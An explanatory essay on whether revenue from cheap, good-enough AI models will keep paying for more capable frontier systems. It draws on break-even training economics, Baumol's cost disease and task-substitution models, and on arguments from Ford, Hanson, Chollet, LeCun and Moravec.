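# Will the economic return from AI pay for more capable systems if cheaper, narrower ones already do useful work?

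## What the question asks and how a training run pays for itself

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies spend large sums on each new generation of models before selling it, and count on sales to recover the money. So far, more spending has produced more capable models, but it is less certain that customers will keep paying for the improvement. Plenty of practical work, such as summarising a document or answering a routine customer question, needs only modest ability. If a cheap system already does that work well, buyers have little reason to pay for a better one, and investors have little reason to fund it. Progress towards human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do at a comparable standard, could then stall for lack of money even if it were technically possible.

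Funding for more capable general models could fall short in several ways. Investors might stop funding them, increase their budgets more slowly than before, or move the money to other kinds of AI, such as robots or software for a single industry. In the last case, total spending on AI could rise while work on the most capable general models shrank. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often not evidence for the others.

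### Training, inference and the kinds of model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, specialised chips process huge quantities of text and other data, adjusting the parameters until the model produces useful output. Afterwards the parameters stop changing, and the developer or a customer can run the model on new requests, which is called inference. Training cost is the one-time cost of developing a model, including research and failed experiments, while inference cost recurs every time someone uses it. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) gives estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI released in 2020, and more than $100 million for GPT-4, released in 2023.

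Developers measure and sell usage in tokens, which are small units of data, typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI charges per million tokens, separately for those a customer sends and those the model generates.

Training and inference both cost more as a model gets larger, though not equally. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which training takes about six calculations per parameter for each training token, and inference takes about two per parameter for each token sold. A developer that doubles both the parameters and the training data therefore pays four times as much for training and twice as much to produce each token, unless better chips or methods lower these costs.

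A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, and usually among the most expensive to develop. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing. A cheaper general model also handles many kinds of task, but it is smaller, older or less capable than a frontier model. Developers often sell both. On OpenAI's price list for its GPT-6 family, the top model, Astra, costs $10 per million tokens sent in and $50 per million generated. The smallest, Luna, costs a hundredth as much, at 10 cents and 50 cents.

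A narrow system, by contrast, is built or tuned for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or spotting faults on a production line. People who discuss "cheap AI" often treat cheap and narrow systems as the same thing. Much of today's cheap AI is a smaller version of last year's general models, and it can still translate a letter, write a short program and explain a tax form. One way to make such a model is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "commodity intelligence" for distilled models that run on older hardware or on a customer's own device. It also compares prices per million generated tokens, listing $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, and about $2.19 at launch for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 is an open-weight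 model, meaning that its developer published the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The two models differ in age and ability, so the elevenfold gap shows how widely prices vary but doesn't compare prices for equal quality.

The argument about cheap AI is older than these models. In *AI is possible .. but AI won't happen* (1997), Humphrys predicted "silent, pre-linguistic, animal-like machines" that would learn from experience and do jobs that require no abstract reasoning, such as farming, mining and clearing landmines. He also expected ever better programs for restricted domains, such as chess programs and expert systems (software that applies a specialist's rules). In *The Hardest Problem in the History of Science* (2000), he forecast animal-level AI for the early twenty-first century and human-level AI much later. Animal-level AI can perceive, move, learn and do routine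 jobs but lacks human abstract reasoning. In the present debate, it represents useful AI well below human level.

A cheap machine that converses fluently on almost any subject fits neither of his categories. It competes with a frontier model for nearly all of that model's customers, while a narrow system takes away only one kind of work. But a distilled model exists only because somebody first paid to train a more capable one, so a halt in frontier funding would eventually affect the market for cheap models too.

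### The break-even condition

The simplest test of whether a model is worth training compares what it will earn over its life with what it costs to develop. Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, an economic study of service firms that buy AI by usage, state it for a single supplier. In words:

(price − running cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

The margin is the price minus the running cost, both per unit of usage. Lifetime usage is an expected figure, because the developer has to commit the money before the first sale. It is also discounted, so usage several years away counts for less than usage next month.

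Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train. The developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 per million on running the model, which leaves $6 per million to cover the training cost. The developer would need to sell about 667 trillion tokens to break even. (This example uses one price for all tokens and ignores discounting.) *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. By October 2026, OpenRouter was carrying 164 trillion tokens a week. Breaking even would therefore take about four weeks of OpenRouter's entire traffic, including free usage.

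Higher volume helps because the training cost does not grow with use. To work out when an organisation should replace an employee with AI, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, divide the fixed training cost by the number of times the organisation deploys the system, then add the running cost. In the example, at 667 trillion tokens, the training cost is $6 per million tokens, which uses up the whole margin. At twice that volume it falls to $3, and the developer keeps the other $3 as profit. The running cost stays at $4 per million tokens at any volume.

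If a competitor forces the developer to charge $7 instead of $10, the price falls by 30 percent but the margin halves, and the developer must now sell about 1,333 trillion tokens. A frontier model's lifetime usage depends heavily on its lead time, the number of months between its release and the arrival of a much cheaper rival of similar ability.

The cost of training is hard to determine. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, found no clean way to calculate what OpenAI's GPT-5 had cost to develop, because part of the research behind earlier models also went into GPT-5, and some experiments failed without directly changing how the company trained it. An analyst who counts only the final training run will get a much smaller figure than one who counts the whole research programme. Zhang and colleagues add that developers release several versions from one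 trained base and use what they learned in the next, so the condition applies more strongly to a series of models than to any single release.

### When an older model is already on sale

The break-even condition is enough for a newcomer with nothing else to sell. An established developer faces a harder test because it could keep selling the model it already has on the market.

Suppose the old model would earn another $3 billion of margin if the developer trained nothing new, and that the new model will replace it completely. The new model costs $4 billion to train, as before. If it earns $5 billion of margin, it covers its training cost with $1 billion left over, but the developer is $2 billion worse off than if it had kept the old model. To be worth training, the new model must earn at least $7 billion. At a margin of $6 per million tokens, the developer must sell about 1,167 trillion tokens,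 75% more than it needs to cover the training cost alone.

What counts in this version is the marginal return: the extra profit a new model brings compared with continuing to sell the existing one, set against its training cost. The condition becomes:

new model's margin − margin the old model would have earned ≥ training cost

Zhang and colleagues use the same comparison in their theory of when a developer releases a new version. They weigh the extra profit the new version would bring over the current one against the fixed cost of a release, such as safety work and evaluation. In their model, developers hold back small improvements until the accumulated gain justifies that cost.

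Most of the dispute about cheap AI depends on the difference between whether current models are profitable to run and whether the next one is worth training. Frontier models can be useful, popular and profitable to run, and the next one may still not be worth training if the current one already does nearly everything customers will pay for. But if the next model makes enough new paid work possible, it may be a good investment even though cheap models handle most requests.

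How much new work a better model opens up depends on the customers. Hao and Merrill suppose that each potential customer has a minimum quality below which the model is of no use to them, so better models reach more buyers and command higher prices. The return on extra training then depends on how many customers have a minimum just above the current quality. Under their starting assumption, in which each equal step in quality adds less demand than the one before, current spending on training is higher than a profit-maximising company would choose. Current trends would maximise profit only if demand rose almost in proportion to quality. The calculation assumes a single seller, which is a serious simplification in this market.

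Competition reduces both what a new model must earn to be worth training and what it is likely to earn. The old model would have earned the full $3 billion only if rivals released no newer models, but they do. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and that newer models from other developers take about four fifths of what it loses. The developer's own later models take between a tenth and a third, depending on the method of estimation. OpenRouter's customers can switch supplier unusually easily, and revenue in dollars falls more slowly than share because the market is growing. Still, if rivals would have cut the old model's remaining margin from $3 billion to $1 billion, the new one needs to earn only $5 billion to be worth training. But those rivals will also take customers from the new model, which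 makes the $5 billion harder to reach.

### Value, revenue and profit

A useful model can be a poor investment because its developer keeps only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose a company pays a developer $10 for a million tokens and uses them to do work that would otherwise have cost it $100. The developer spends $4 on running the model. Society gains $96, which is the $100 saved less the $4 of resources used. The company keeps $90 of that, and the developer is left with a margin of $6 to put toward the cost of training. If its margins only just cover that cost, its profit is zero.

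If competition pushes the price down to $5, the work is worth as much as before and society still gains $96, but the margin shrinks to $1 and the developer would have to sell 4,000 trillion tokens to recover its $4 billion. Forecasts that AI will add a great deal to the economy are therefore not enough by themselves to show that anyone will recover the cost of training it. Nor is rising revenue, if running and training costs rise as quickly.

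Some of a developer's profit comes from customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival, so it is not new value. Zhang and colleagues compared this profit with the benefit that customers get from a better model without paying for it. Under their main pricing assumption, and with rivals' plans held fixed, the profit taken from rivals was about three quarters of the unpaid benefit. Under these assumptions, an improvement in capability is worth 17 percent more to society than to the company deciding whether to fund it, so private funding could run short while further progress was still worth its cost.

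### Four positions

People who accept the sufficiency argument expect cheap, limited AI to do most paid work. More capable models would then earn too little extra to justify their training cost, and investors would stop funding them. The most direct opponents of this argument think that the hardest tasks are worth the most, and that a frontier model can repay its cost from a fairly small amount of work that cheaper systems cannot do. A third group expects the market to split. Frontier models would serve what *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) calls a "premium tier" of demand, while good-enough models would serve a "mass tier", so frontier funding would continue but grow only as fast as premium sales allow. Others doubt that present sales will determine whether funding continues, since, as Sevilla and colleagues point out, investors often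 accept years of losses in the hope of much larger profits later. These doubters also argue that a developer that stops training new models soon loses its customers to competitors that continue.

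## The case that cheap systems will be enough and funding will dry up

The sufficiency argument starts from the work that employers pay for and ends with what investors will fund. It has four premises:

1. Most paid tasks need less than human-level ability.
2. Cheaper systems, narrow or general, do those tasks at lower cost than frontier models.
3. Investors pay for a more capable model only if its marginal return justifies the training cost.
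4. No other funder, such as a government or a philanthropist, steps in when investors leave.

If all four are true, funding for more capable general models stops before they reach human level, even if researchers know how to go further. If one of them is only partly true, funding is more likely to slow down or move elsewhere than to stop.

### What each premise contributes

How much business is left for a frontier model depends on how much customers would pay for the tasks that cheap systems cannot do, rather than on the number of those tasks. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and a single frontier developer keeps 60 cents of each dollar of its sales after running costs, as in the earlier example. If cheaper systems take 90 percent of the spending, the remaining $10 billion yields a margin of $6 billion, which covers a $4 billion training run within a year. If they take 98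 percent, the margin is only $1.2 billion a year, and the developer would need more than three years to recover the cost. Rivals would probably have caught up by then. Funding would therefore stop only if cheap systems took nearly all of the spending, rather than just most of it. At some share between 90 and 98 percent, a developer could still afford a new model, but a smaller or later one, and spending on new models would grow more slowly.

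A cheap system that can do a task may still lose the sale, because customers also count the cost of its errors and of paying somebody to handle the cases it gets wrong. In an essay on human-like AI, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) observes that narrow systems often improve quickly at their own tasks but fail when something unexpected happens. If cheaper systems win only in industries where work is predictable, money will move towards tools for those industries, and frontier models will keep the rest of the market.

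If investors judge a model by what it will earn in the next few years, weak demand for extra ability will soon reduce training budgets. But some investors may be betting on a much larger return later. Their money could keep budgets growing long after most customers were satisfied. If these investors lost patience one by one, growth would slow before it stopped.

Without the last premise, the loss of private money would only change who pays. A government that wanted human-level AI for military or scientific reasons would not have to sell anything, so a weak market would not deter it. But it might spend less than private investors had, which would slow progress, or prefer other kinds of AI.

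A complete stop requires all four premises to be true, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each premise had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of a stop by this route would be 24 percent. The first two are probably correlated, since better cheap systems make both more plausible, and that raises the figure somewhat.

### Where the argument comes from

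No early writer appears to have put all four premises together. Several people supplied parts of the argument, usually while making a different point.

Humphrys reached a similar conclusion for reasons unrelated to funding. He predicted useful animal-like machines, but expected the wider AI project to fall apart "somewhere around the Homo erectus stage", well short of human ability. He thought that much of human intelligence lies in culture, which our ancestors developed over about two million years on a planet with no other intelligent life. AIs raised one at a time in laboratories would have no such society, and no room left on Earth to build one. In his 2000 talk, Humphrys added that any AI society would be under outside pressure from the start and would fail more easily than human societies did. He considered money only when forecasting simpler machines, doubting that anyone would buy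 a robot vacuum cleaner for £5,000.

Language models have since weakened his reason for expecting a stall, because they learn from the written record of human culture and do not have to develop a culture of their own. But if the sufficiency argument is right, we should still expect the outcome he described, with useful machines everywhere and no human-level AI.

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that a general-purpose mind cannot outperform specialised ones at their own jobs, and that truly human-like thought would need something close to human brain tissue. The closer the imitation, he wrote, the more cost-efficient it would be "to just make a human". His claim about tissue is speculative, but the economic point is sounder. A company can hire a person for a task too hard for cheap AI, so wages limit what it will pay for a human-level system. Still,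 that limit is high for expensive specialists, and it does not apply to work that no person could do in time.

A more recent version of the argument relies on competition. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, compare AI systems to companies in a market, where those that perform too poorly disappear. They expect users to neglect models that are "too costly, too unreliable, or insufficiently accurate" for a task in favour of systems that suit it better. They still propose aiming for AI that can quickly learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. Their argument therefore supports shifting funding towards specialised systems and research on fast learning, but gives no reason to expect funding to stop altogether.

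*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry in an essay competition on the future of AI, makes the most explicit prediction that people will lose interest in AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means something close to human-level AI. The essay's author bets that, given equal data and computing power, a thousand narrow networks would beat one AGI at any real business or military objective. The AGI would need longer training and more checks on its behaviour, and would take longer to answer. People would "never bother with AGI" once they noticed that narrow systems did almost everything they wanted.

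The same author thought AGI was more likely than not within five to ten years, and expected developers to prove they could build it before giving it up. Funding would then end after human-level AI had arrived, which differs from the outcome in the sufficiency argument. The claim that an AGI would need thousands of times more computation is also a guess, not a measurement. Eric Drexler's proposal to provide advanced AI as specialised services shares the preference for narrow systems but does not depend on that guess.

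### Four business reasons not to build AGI

*Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four such reasons.

The first argument is that most companies that use machine learning stick to simple models, since good data scientists avoid complicated models when simpler ones work. Large models come from the few technology companies that can afford them and have a reason to build them. The post treats a billion parameters as very large, but many small models now exceed that size. Its argument was stronger when companies that wanted a model usually had to build it. Today a company can pay for a frontier model by the token and leave the training cost to the developer, so its reluctance to train large models is weak evidence about whether it will buy access to one.

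The second reason is that each doubling of a model's size improves its performance less than the previous doubling did. The post also includes the counterargument that the best software product can earn far more than the second best, so a small technical lead might still be worth a lot.

The third reason is that general systems are harder to test. Before releasing a new version, a software company tests it on the jobs it is supposed to do. This is manageable for a system with a few jobs, but an AGI would need tests for almost any task, including ones nobody had thought of yet, and the company would have to show that the system really was general. This makes general systems more expensive to develop, which favours narrow ones. But developers already sell general models without proving that they work on every task, and leave much of the checking to customers. The burden is probably heaviest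 in work such as medicine, where a mistake can do serious harm.

The last reason is opportunity cost, meaning what a company gives up by spending its money on AGI. The post's author thinks people have a comparative advantage in planning, and machines in tasks such as analysing large numbers of images, so most companies should hire people and buy technology that complements them.

Comparative advantage depends on what each worker or machine would otherwise be doing. Suppose that in one day a company's computer can check 10,000 images or write one business plan, while an employee can check 100 images or write one plan. The company gives up 10,000 checked images if the computer writes the plan but only 100 if the employee does, so it should give the planning to the employee, even though the computer is equally good at it.

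That advice holds while computing is scarce. Once the company has checked all the images it needs to, or can rent another day of computing for less than a day's wages, it will let the computer write the plan too. Falling computing costs therefore weaken this reason for hiring people, even if AI gets no better at planning.

The four reasons explain why most companies would not try to build AGI, but frontier development depends on only a handful of large developers and their investors. The post's author accepts that a few companies have the resources and motivation to build it. The reasons support a forecast that most business spending will go to simple or narrow tools, which could happen while a few developers continued to fund frontier models.

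### When customers cannot afford better AI

Martin Ford, the founder of a Silicon Valley software company, also thought that progress might halt before human-level AI, but for another reason. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (Ford, 2009), he argued that technology could "essentially kill itself off". He expected narrow AI to attract most commercial investment and take over a large share of routine jobs. Workers are also customers, so lost wages would reduce sales, and companies would cut more jobs in response. People who still had jobs would see this and start saving, which could reduce spending well before most of the jobs had gone. Ford argued that truly intelligent machines would require trillions of dollars, which no investor would provide without expecting a healthy market for the result.

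Ford applied a similar test to advanced nanotechnology, which might one day build objects molecule by molecule. Even if production cost almost nothing, he wrote, investors would be unlikely to pay for the research unless they could protect their rights to the product and profit from them. His argument is an early version of the premise that funding depends on the developer's return rather than the technology's value to society.

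Ford's account of demand is nearly the reverse of the sufficiency argument, in which customers can afford a better model but see no reason to pay for it. In his account, they may want the better model but have lost the income to buy it, and the slump would also hurt sellers of cheap AI. Ford thought weak consumer spending might at first push venture capital towards robots and AI that reduced labour costs, so funding would move to narrower AI before it dried up.

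Ford also recalled that funders had moved away from research on human-level AI once before, after optimistic predictions in the 1980s. Funders left then because results fell far short of what researchers had promised, not because customers were satisfied or poor, so the episode does not directly support either argument.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Take Both Econ, Tech Seriously* that falling wages do not make income disappear, because any share of output that workers lose goes to owners of capital. Companies can then make what rich people want, and Hanson saw no reason for innovation to be harder in elite products than in mass-market ones.

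Suppose an economy earns $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. If automation then reduces total wages to $30 and output stays the same, owners receive $70. Total demand is still $100 as long as they spend or invest the extra $30. If they leave $10 of it idle, demand falls to $90, and companies are likely to cut production. So the disagreement is about what owners do with their extra income and how quickly the change happens.

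Ford (2009), in *Why I Think Robin Hanson Is Wrong*, based his answer mainly on the speed of the change. He took up Hanson's own suggestion that machines could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent within four years, and imagined unemployment passing 15 and then 20 percent and homeowners no longer paying mortgages they didn't expect to repay. In this scenario, consumption and investment would fall together, whatever share of income went to owners. Hanson answered that a sudden change would be disruptive, but that disruption does not imply falling production. Ford pointed to the recession then under way, in which production had fallen.

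The recession shows that a sudden shock can reduce output, but the recession ended. A temporary slump would delay AI funding, which would stop permanently only if demand stayed weak for decades.

In a debate on the forum LessWrong, readers suggested other sources of demand. People without jobs might own shares in robot companies, or receive payments from a government that taxed those companies. Companies would also have to buy fuel, parts and materials for their machines. Ford replied that ownership would become concentrated in a shrinking elite, and that only people are final consumers. He noted that GDP (the total value of goods and services an economy produces) includes the steel General Motors buys only as part of the finished car.

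He was right about the steel. However, GDP counts new machinery and data centres as investment when companies buy them, so building AI is itself a source of demand. Ford accepted that investment counts, but said that businesses invest only when they expect people to buy something later. Those people could be wealthy owners or people living on government payments, not just wage earners. Ford himself wanted governments to supplement most people's incomes, so the reply about government money is close to his own remedy. Dividends are a weaker answer because they help only shareholders.

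Ford's argument also depends on routine jobs being automated well before human-level AI is built, an order he assumed because he thought automating those jobs was much easier. If the two arrived close together, the fall in demand would come too late to prevent the investment. Sixteen years after the book appeared, Ford called it prescient in *Download my free book about how AI will automate jobs*, citing its forecast that AI would be the next "killer app". By then investment in more capable AI was rising fast, and the collapse in consumer demand had not happened.

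### Money drawn to language models

Another worry is that cheap, useful AI has already drawn money away from work on human-level AI, even as frontier budgets grow. Large language models, the models behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next token in a text. If they cannot reach human level, their commercial success could be drawing money to research that won't lead there.

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, made this case in a June 2024 interview. He estimated that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said the company's success had led laboratories to stop publishing their most advanced research and had drawn nearly everyone into work on language models. He described these models as "an off-ramp on the path to AGI".

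Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, holds a similar view. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, he agreed that researchers were neglecting other areas, and said he tells graduate students not to work on language models because large companies put enormous resources into them. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he was still calling for a new approach in April 2026. LeCun also co-wrote the paper on specialisation with Goldfeder and colleagues, which explains that research stays concentrated because shared tools and tests for one kind of model make further work on it easier, so researchers explore fewer alternatives.

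The diversion matters for human-level AI only if language models are a dead end. One of LeCun's arguments is that their errors build up. If a model has a probability *e* of making a mistake at each token, the chance that a text of *n* tokens contains no mistakes is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an average of one mistake per thousand tokens, a thousand-token text has about a 37 percent chance of having none. But the formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that tests its work and fixes its mistakes can do much better.

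Results on Chollet's own test also count against the idea that language models are a dead end. The test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of visual puzzles meant to reward learning a new rule over recalling a familiar one. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post with later updates, OpenAI's o1 scored 32 percent, and its successor o3 scored about 76 percent, or 87 percent with more computation. OpenAI developed both from language models. Some of the money that language models attracted paid for progress on a problem Chollet had chosen to expose their weaknesses, though the results do not prove that this approach leads to human-level AI.

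Investors have since put substantial sums into other approaches. LeCun favours systems that learn how the world changes and use that knowledge to plan. His company, AMI Labs, launched in December 2025 and raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round in March 2026, according to Value the Markets' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Beyond Language Models*. Its backers included the chipmaker NVIDIA and Bezos Expeditions, the investment company of Amazon's founder. The round raised roughly ten times the estimated cost of training GPT-4, which was $100 million or more, so a lack of money need not prevent a serious first attempt at such a system.

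The funding round shows that investors will pay for a route to human-level AI before it has a product to sell, which counts against the premise that funding follows the marginal return on sales. But one round cannot show how much such research would have received if language models had been less successful. Their success may even have helped, by making investors more willing to bet on AI of any kind.

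### Whether society needs human-level AI

Some people who accept much of the sufficiency argument use it to argue about what society should do. They think existing or narrow systems can deliver most of the benefits people hope for, so there is little reason to build human-level AI even if somebody would pay for it.

In a 2025 comment quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, said that even if development stopped with that year's leading models, there would still be "a decade of major changes" in fields such as medicine, law and education as people worked out how to use them. If he is right, most of the value of current models is still to come. That weakens the case for investing in a new model, because the existing one could keep earning money as customers found more uses for it, at least until rivals took those customers away.

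*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* gives risk as much weight as cost. It recommends narrow systems whose parameters stay fixed after training, arguing that they cannot form new memories and so cannot carry out multi-stage plans. This safeguard no longer works, because software can feed a record of earlier steps back to a model and let it pursue a long plan without any change to its parameters. A case for avoiding AGI on safety grounds would need some other limit on what narrow systems can do.

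It is also unclear how many of the benefits require more capable AI. Kelly argues that science requires more than intelligence. No system could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because somebody would still have to run the experiments. Where experiments limit progress, a smarter model would add less than its developers hope. But Brynjolfsson expects human-like AI to be more robust and flexible than narrow systems, and to help people understand their own minds.

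Developers would not necessarily stop building human-level AI even if society could do well without it. They and their investors respond to their own expected profits, so a decision to stop would have to come from governments or an agreement among developers.

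## The case that the hardest tasks are worth the most

Opponents of the sufficiency argument expect the return on more capable AI to rise as AI approaches human level, because the price of a task depends on its scarcity. Once cheap AI has made most kinds of work abundant, the work it cannot do will be scarce, and customers will pay a great deal for a model that can do it. They are responding to the claim that if cheap systems can do 95 percent of paid tasks, the remaining 5 percent seems too small a market to pay for a frontier model.

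### Why the remaining work gains value

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, but people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so spending moves to services that improve slowly. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this idea, known as Baumol's cost disease, to automation and argued that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose AI did a builder's drawings, permits and ordering instantly and for free. The number of new houses would still depend on how fast people lay bricks, and bricklayers could charge more than before.

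How far scarce tasks hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. Below 1, scarce tasks hold back the whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call them "weak links". Both papers use a constant-elasticity production function, which for equally important tasks is:

Y = [average of Yᵢ^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

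Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task *i*, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

Y = 1 ÷ (average of 1/Yᵢ)

Suppose each task's output, Yᵢ, and total output both start at 1. AI then automates half the tasks and makes their output unlimited, while people still produce 1 unit of each remaining task. For the automated tasks, 1/Yᵢ falls to zero, so the average of 1/Yᵢ across all tasks is 0.5 and total output, its reciprocal, is 2. Automating half the tasks can therefore at most double output, however good AI becomes at them. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the limit is 10 times the starting level, and with 95 percent it is 20 times.

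The last tasks to be automated therefore add the most output. Automating the first 80 percent of tasks adds 4 units, while going from 95 to 96 percent adds 5, raising the limit from 20 to 25. The pattern also holds if AI multiplies the output of each automated task by ten rather than making it unlimited. Total output is then 5.3 at 90 percent automation, 6.9 at 95 percent and 10 at 100 percent, so the last 5 percent of tasks adds almost twice as much as the 5 percent before it.

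Spending shifts toward the tasks that remain scarce. Suppose AI multiplies the output of half the tasks by 100, and competition keeps prices close to costs. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the automated half's share of all spending falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent. A cheap system could then do half of the economy's tasks and bring in very little revenue, while nearly all the money went to people doing the other half. A more capable model could earn some of that money by doing tasks in the other half.

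Something like this has already happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income going to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. They take this as a sign that the elasticity is below 1. Anyone who sells an abundant form of AI could see their share of income fall in the same way.

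### If one task can stand in for another

The argument weakens if customers can work around the tasks AI can't do. A company whose AI cannot negotiate might publish fixed prices instead. The table shows how total output changes at different elasticities when AI multiplies the output of half the tasks by 100, and later does the same for the other half. Total output starts at 1 and ends at 100 in every row.

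| Elasticity of substitution | Output after the first half | Added by the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 49.5 |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, almost all of the gain comes only once AI can do the hard ones. At an elasticity of 1 or more, unlimited output of even one task would make total output unlimited, so no bottleneck would remain. If tasks are perfect substitutes, the hard ones are worth no more than the easy ones, and a buyer who can get the easy ones cheaply has less reason to pay extra for the hard ones.

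Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3. They base it on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly give figures between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks must be lower still. But the studies cover whole industries using earlier machines, so they don't show how readily an office would rearrange its work around a cheap AI model. Companies also usually have more ways to rearrange their work over ten years than over one. An elasticity well below 1 is therefore a reasonable assumption for the economy as a whole, but a less reliable one for any particular customer.

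The limits also rise if people can change jobs. In the version by Aghion and colleagues, workers spread evenly over the tasks AI cannot do. When AI takes over half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and produces twice as much, so the limit rises from 2 to 4. At 90 percent automation, each remaining task has ten times as many workers, and the limit rises from 10 to 100. At 95 percent, it rises from 20 to 400.

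Job changes therefore make incomplete automation much more valuable, which helps the sellers of cheap systems. The later tasks still add the most, since going from 95 to 96 percent automation would now raise the limit from 400 to 625. The calculation assumes that a former translator can rewire a house as well as an electrician. Real labour markets lie between this case and one in which nobody changes jobs.

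### The same mathematics in the hands of sceptics

If the last tasks hold most of the value, the earlier ones are worth less than they seem. Jones, who helped develop the argument, uses it mainly to explain why AI may take decades to transform the economy. He and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all the work of today's software with infinite productivity, total output would rise by only about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI did the same for half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by 50 percent at the same elasticity, but by less than 20 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

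Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth under two scenarios. In the first, the past pattern of automation across American business continues, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite around 2060, once AI can do every task.

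Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up substantially only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that he holds this view even though he accepts that AI's abilities will keep improving very rapidly.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. The paper puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent a year by 2040, but forecasts at least 30 percent by then. The dispute is mostly about timing, which matters to investors. At a required return of 10 percent a year, a profit of $1 trillion is worth about $22 billion today if it arrives in 40 years and about $386 billion if it arrives in ten.

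AI may still sell well even if the economy as a whole grows slowly. *Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) argues that weak total growth is compatible with radical change in large sectors. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a 2 percent gain would be worth $2 trillion a year, or 500 times the cost of the $4 billion training run in the earlier example. A developer that kept even 1 percent of that gain would earn $20 billion a year. The sceptics' mathematics is therefore a much stronger argument against explosive growth than against building the next frontier model.

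### From a valuable task to a profitable model

Competition among developers can pass most of a model's value to customers, especially on the hardest tasks. Those tasks were expensive because few people could do them, and that scarcity ends once several developers automate them. The argument therefore depends on a developer staying ahead long enough to profit.

A more capable general model may also fail to do the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. Rewiring a building takes physical work as well as knowledge, and people watch professional sport largely because other people are playing it. More training might produce a model that gives electricians better advice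 without removing the bottleneck. Investors would then have good reason to move their money from frontier models to robots.

The order in which machines take over tasks matters too. Jones and Tonetti rely on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as chess, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room. If that continues, the last tasks to be automated will include much of what Humphrys expected animal-like machines to do first. AI with the physical skill of an animal could then earn the highest returns, and further progress in abstract reasoning might earn comparatively little.

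Even if training eventually automates everything, the early steps bring in much less than the late ones. At an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, going from 50 to 60 percent of tasks automated raises the limit on output from 2 to 2.5, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises it from 5 to 10. Investors who want each model's revenue to fund the next could stop investing before they reach the profitable steps. The case for continued funding therefore depends on either enough income along the way or a final return large enough to justify the wait.

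### Moravec's ladder

Hans Moravec, the roboticist after whom Moravec's paradox is named, expected sales of each kind of robot to pay for better ones. *Rise of the Robots* (1999) proposed starting with a "navigation head" the size of a basketball that companies could fit to vehicles they already owned. Moravec counted 10,000 guided factory vehicles, 100,000 cleaning machines and perhaps a million forklift trucks that might take one. Income and experience from these would lead to a robot vacuum cleaner costing about $1,000, then to machines with arms that could dust and tidy, and then to four generations of "universal robots".

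| Generation | Comparable animal | Computing power (MIPS) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore, if programmed for it |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | Abstract reasoning |

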